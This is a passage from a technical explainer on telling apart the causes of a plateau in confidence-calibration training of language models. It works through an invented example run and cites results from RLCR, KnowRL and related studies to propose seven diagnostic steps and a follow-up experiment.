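An outside predictor can also do better than the model if it has the right answer to some questions that the model gets wrong. The model with 90 true beliefs and ten false ones holds them all equally firmly, so privileged access to that firmness would leave its AUROC at 0.50. A second model that flagged six of the false answers and none of the true ones would have an AUROC of 0.80.

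## How to tell the explanations apart

A flat curve looks the same whether a model has reached the best possible score, has no more information about its errors, or gets a reward that no longer provides a useful training signal. Seven steps can separate these explanations. The early ones mostly need existing checkpoints and more test answers, while the later ones need new training runs.

This example, an invented training run, uses the questions from the earlier ceiling calculation, so the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of them and a 30% chance on the other half. Its Brier score falls to 0.21 and stays there. The model states 77% confidence in half of its answers and 43% in the rest, and both figures match its accuracy on those answers.

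### Step 1: Confirm that progress has stopped

The trainer repeats the run with at least three random seeds, tests every checkpoint on the same questions, and continues training well past the flat stretch. If the plateau is real, every run levels off at a similar score and stays there. If the flat stretch is due to chance, it appears in only some of the runs. If the model is just learning slowly, the score rises again with longer training.

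Asking every checkpoint the same questions several times makes small gains detectable. In the example, if each checkpoint answers a new set of 1,000 questions once, the change in Brier score between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.008. If both checkpoints answer the same 1,000 questions 16 times each, the standard error falls to about 0.002.

Error bars can mislead if they leave out differences between training runs. Damani and colleagues report a 95% interval of about ±0.04 for RLCR's AUROC on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They used bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the test answers and recalculates the score on each. The interval shows how much the score depends on which questions were tested, but not how much it would change if they repeated the training.

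A good fit from a curve that levels off is only weak evidence of a plateau, because a curve that keeps rising may fit just as well. For example, two different curves stay within half a point of all seven scores that Kale and Dhami published for Llama on its own labels. If n is the number of five-iteration blocks, the curve 33.56 + 11(1 − 0.7ⁿ) levels off at about 44.6%, while 33.56 + 5.1 ln(1 + n) keeps rising. The curves would differ by about two points at iteration 60 and by more than five at iteration 120.

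In the example, three runs stop between 0.207 and 0.213, and doubling the length of training improves the average by only 0.001.

### Step 2: Find the part of the Brier score that stalled

Splitting the Brier score into calibration error and resolution shows whether the problem is the level of confidence or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model's abilities keep changing, calibration error should stay above zero. A run at its ceiling should have almost no calibration error and as much resolution as the questions allow. Resolution should be low whether information is missing or the training signal is weak, so the split can't tell those two explanations apart.

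The Brier score alone can favour a model that is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Damani and colleagues' correctness-trained model had a Brier score of 0.09, better than RLCR's 0.17, but its AUROC was only 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR. The correctness-trained model had a good Brier score because it was highly confident in every answer and 91% of its answers were right. RLCR was far too cautious, with an ECE of 0.30. Rescaling RLCR's confidence could have lowered its Brier score to about 0.08.

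Decisions about which questions to attempt can have the same problem. Yang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B on rationales written by a larger model. It chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its choices were correct, fewer than if it had chosen to solve every question. The version trained with reinforcement learning made the correct choice 87.8% of the time.

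Small tests make the split between calibration error and resolution unreliable. With 1,000 answers in ten groups, chance alone adds about 0.002 to each. In the example, resolution is 0.03 and calibration error is zero, so adjusting the level of confidence can't improve the score.

### Step 3: Estimate the ceiling from repeated attempts

The model attempts each test question K times. If s attempts succeed, an unbiased estimate of p² is

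s(s − 1) / (K(K − 1))

This is the share of pairs of attempts in which both are right. Three successes in four attempts give 6/12, or 0.50. Squaring the success rate gives 0.56, and it overestimates p² on average because chance variation adds p(1 − p)/K. Across the example's questions, squaring would give an average of 0.49 with four attempts, while the true mean of p² is 0.45.

The average of these estimates is the highest possible reward for confidence based on the question alone. Subtracting this average from accuracy gives the lowest possible Brier score, 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. Subtracting the square of accuracy from the average gives the available resolution, 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 questions, the estimate of available resolution has a standard error of about 0.002. With four attempts at each, the standard error would roughly double.

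If the ceiling explanation is right, the run's Brier score should equal the lowest possible one. In the example, it is 0.06 higher, because the model has achieved only 0.03 of the possible 0.09 reduction in the score. The ceiling therefore doesn't explain the plateau.

The attempts must use the same sampling temperature as the answers in the test. At temperature zero, all attempts at a question are nearly identical, so the formula treats almost every question as certain to succeed or certain to fail. Damani and colleagues tested their models at temperature zero, so those answers can't provide a useful estimate, but they also drew 32 replies to each training question at a temperature of 0.7, which would be enough. Tan and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each test question in most of their experiments, but only two, the minimum the formula allows, for Qwen3 4B on DeepMath-103K.

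A run that reaches this ceiling can still improve, because confidence stated after an answer can do better than the ceiling. To check for this, the trainer can compare the model's confidence in right and wrong replies to the same question. If the right replies tend to have higher confidence, the model is using information from the answer itself.

### Step 4: Look for information the model doesn't state

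The trainer freezes the stalled checkpoint and uses other methods to predict which of its answers are right. These include a probe on its activations, a separate classifier that reads its replies, its token probabilities, and agreement among its answers. The probe and classifier must learn from questions that are not in the test.

Each prediction also needs the same kind of rescaling, or differences in calibration will hide differences in information. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, RLCR's stated confidence and a classifier applied to the correctness-trained model's replies both had an AUROC of 0.60, but the Brier score was 0.24 for the stated confidence and 0.11 for the classifier.

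If another readout does better than the stated confidence, the stated confidence leaves out available information about the errors, which favours a problem with the training signal over a lack of information. If no readout does better, the result is much weaker evidence, because the readouts may be too weak. On mathematics, for example, the separate classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78, as did RLCR after a warm-up, compared with 0.67 for RLCR without one. But Damani and colleagues' linear probe reached only 0.65 and answer probability 0.52, so those two readouts alone would have wrongly suggested that there was no more information to find.

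These readouts were used to assess the correctness-trained model, so they don't show that the RLCR checkpoint already had this information. A classifier can also detect mistakes using knowledge that the original model lacks, so a probe on the stalled checkpoint's own activations gives more direct evidence.

The easiest check is to have the model analyse the same answer several times and average the confidences it states. A large improvement would mean random variation in stated confidence is part of the problem. When Damani and colleagues tried this on seven datasets, the Brier score improved only modestly.

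In the example, a probe reaches a Brier score of 0.17 with no calibration error, so its resolution is 0.07. The stalled checkpoint therefore contains enough information to raise the resolution of its stated confidence by at least 0.04.

### Step 5: Change only the training signal

The trainer now runs versions that differ in one part of the training. They use the same model, questions and number of updates, and one version keeps the original signal as a control. Three changes test different causes:

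- **Graded answers instead of consensus:** progress should resume if the model's agreement with itself had stopped teaching it anything.
- **More outcomes per question:** scoring confidence against many attempts should help if luck in single answers was hiding small errors.
- **A warm start:** supervised practice with the whole confidence scale should help if the model never tried the values that would have earned more.

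None of these changes should help a run that has already reached its ceiling. A gain from graded answers is harder to interpret than a gain from the other two changes, because graded answers also add information from outside the model. The gain could mean that the consensus reward had saturated or that the model needed that information.

Tan and colleagues compared rewards using the same model and questions each time. They scaled their combined rewards so that each gives 1 for a right answer with full confidence and 0 for a wrong answer with no confidence. One comparison changed only the weight of a logarithmic penalty. Lowering it from 1 to 0.19 raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on hard HotpotQA-Modified questions from 2.0% to 20.9%, almost the same as with the correctness reward.

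When Damani and colleagues replaced the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one on HotpotQA, AUROC changed only from 0.69 to 0.68, so the choice of scoring rule probably did not limit discrimination. They also gave their correctness-trained model the RLCR instructions for analysing uncertainty, which lowered its Brier score only from 0.37 to 0.35, so the instructions alone explain little of RLCR's advantage.

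A warm start that uses another model's analyses, as Damani and colleagues' mathematics warm-up did, may also teach the model to check its work. A cleaner test would use the model's own analyses with confidence values assigned at random. This would widen the range of confidence values without showing the model which answers warrant high or low confidence.

In the example, the control and the version with more outcomes per question both stay at 0.21, while a version with a warm start like Damani and colleagues' reaches 0.17.

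### Step 6: Change only the information

Adding or removing evidence about the model's errors tests whether the model has too little of it. If so, more evidence should increase the share of available resolution that the model captures, but it may change little if the model fails to use the evidence it already has.

HotpotQA-Modified, Damani and colleagues' version of HotpotQA, is a useful template for this test. Every question has eight paragraphs, so the model can't detect missing evidence by counting them.

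Removing evidence also changes accuracy, so raw Brier scores are misleading. Improvement over a constant forecast is a fairer measure, but a full correction also requires knowing the available resolution on each set, and measuring that takes repeated attempts.

The two classifiers' AUROC rose from 0.66 and 0.65 on the complete questions to 0.77 and 0.79 on the modified ones, which were missing paragraphs of evidence. The AUROC of answer probability fell from 0.72 to 0.61. The absence of the paragraphs seems to have helped predictors that use the text, but the model's answer probabilities did not reflect it. Testing the same questions with and without the paragraphs would rule out other differences between the two test sets as the cause.

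In the example, the trainer removes a paragraph from every harder question, which lowers the model's chance of answering those questions correctly from 30% to 10%. Accuracy falls to 50%, and the available resolution rises to 0.16. The warm-started model captures 0.12 of this, or 75%, compared with 78% before, so the improvement in its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.13 doesn't show better self-knowledge. A model that detected the missing paragraphs could have captured the full 0.16. This one seems not to detect them, perhaps because it trained only on complete questions.

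### Step 7: Measure the model's abilities again and test elsewhere

The trainer repeats the attempts from Step 3 at the start and end of the plateau. If changing abilities caused the plateau, the pass rates on individual questions should differ between the start and end by more than they would between two sets of attempts by an unchanged model. If the mix of training questions caused it, scores on the fixed test should keep improving while the training curve stays flat.

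Testing the model on new subjects shows whether it learned something general or only features of its training questions. Each subject has its own ceiling on resolution, so the trainer has to compare shares of the available resolution there too.

A comparator model can help test whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or only how hard the questions are in general. When Yang and colleagues swapped their trained models, the share of questions attempted differed from the share the solver could answer by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for matched models. The test would be stronger if the comparator learned from the same answers and grades as the model being trained.

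In the example, pass rates don't change during the plateau. The warm-started model captures about three quarters of the available resolution on a new subject. A comparator of the same size, trained on the model's replies and grades, also reaches a Brier score of 0.17 on the original questions.

### The predictions side by side

The table assumes that Step 1 has confirmed the plateau. "Ceiling" means the ceiling for confidence based on the question alone.

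| Explanation | Gap to ceiling | Other readouts | Changing the signal | Adding information | Repeated ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is at its ceiling | None | No better | No gain | Gain if it raises the ceiling | No change |
| The model lacks information about its errors | Yes | No better | Little gain, unless grades add information | Gain | No change |
| A consensus reward has saturated | Usually | Often better | Gain from graded answers | Little gain | No change |
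| Noise hides small errors | Small | Slightly better | Gain from more outcomes per question | Little gain | No change |
| The model doesn't try better confidence values | Yes | Better | Gain from a warm start | Little gain | No change |
| Abilities or questions keep changing | Varies | Better if trained on current answers | Gain once abilities and questions stay fixed | Little gain | Pass rates or question mix change |

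The example best fits the row on untried confidence values. The probe showed that the checkpoint stuck at 0.21 already contained the information needed to improve. Training with the same questions and reward reached 0.17 after a warm start, so 0.21 was not the limit.

The warm start may have widened the range of confidences, taught the model to check its answers, or both, and only the version with random confidence values would separate these effects. The probe and the warm-started model both score 0.17, but they may use different information. If averaging their predictions gives a better score than either alone, their information differs at least partly. The remaining gap of 0.02 could come from missing information or from clues that the model overlooks. The result with missing paragraphs suggests that the model overlooks some clues, but these may not account for the whole gap.

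### A test for KnowRL

Kale and Dhami's published scores allow only part of this procedure. Their curves for two models partly cover Step 1, but they stop at iteration 30 and weren't repeated with different seeds. The SelfAware questions allow a limited version of Step 7's test on new material. The other steps need graded attempts, confidence scores or new training runs, which the paper doesn't report. Kale and Dhami say they have released their code and data, and they trained on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, so other researchers could run the missing tests at modest cost.

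A quick first check is to count how often all eight verdicts agree at iteration 30, with the temperature above zero. If they agree on nearly every task, the consensus reward provides little further training signal.

Kale and Dhami give two explanations for the plateau, a natural limit to self-improvement and a weak training signal. Replacing consensus with graded answers would not decide between them. Both predict that graded answers would help, because grades are outside information and also a stronger signal. The experiment also needs to test a stronger signal that comes from the model itself.

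The smallest experiment that could separate the explanations starts from the iteration-30 checkpoint and uses a fixed set of 3,600 tasks with checkable answers. The model first attempts each task 16 times. Training then rewards each "feasible" or "infeasible" verdict for matching a label, and three versions differ only in where that label comes from:

1. The majority of the model's eight verdicts, as in KnowRL.
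2. Agreement among its solutions, with "feasible" meaning that more than half reach the same answer.
3. The answer key, with "feasible" meaning that more than half of the solutions are right.

The second version uses no outside information, but it should give a stronger signal because the model has attempted the task. All three versions use the same tasks, so the model can't raise its reward by proposing easier ones.

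Training each of the three versions with three seeds would take nine runs of 30 iterations. The test would compare the newly trained model's verdicts on 2,000 other tasks, about half of which it can solve, with its graded attempts at them. The standard error of a difference between two versions would then be about 1.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a gain of three points, which is slightly less than either KnowRL model gained in its first five iterations.

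The possible results have different meanings:

- If the original signal produces further gains, the curve had not reached a lasting plateau, or rewarding verdicts instead of tasks solved the problem.
- If agreement among solutions produces a gain but the original signal doesn't, the training signal was too weak, and the model could still improve without outside information.
- If only the answer key produces a gain, the result favours a natural limit to self-improvement, although a better internal signal might still exist.
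- If no version improves, neither explanation has clear support, and a probe on the iteration-30 checkpoint could show whether the model has information that its verdicts leave out.
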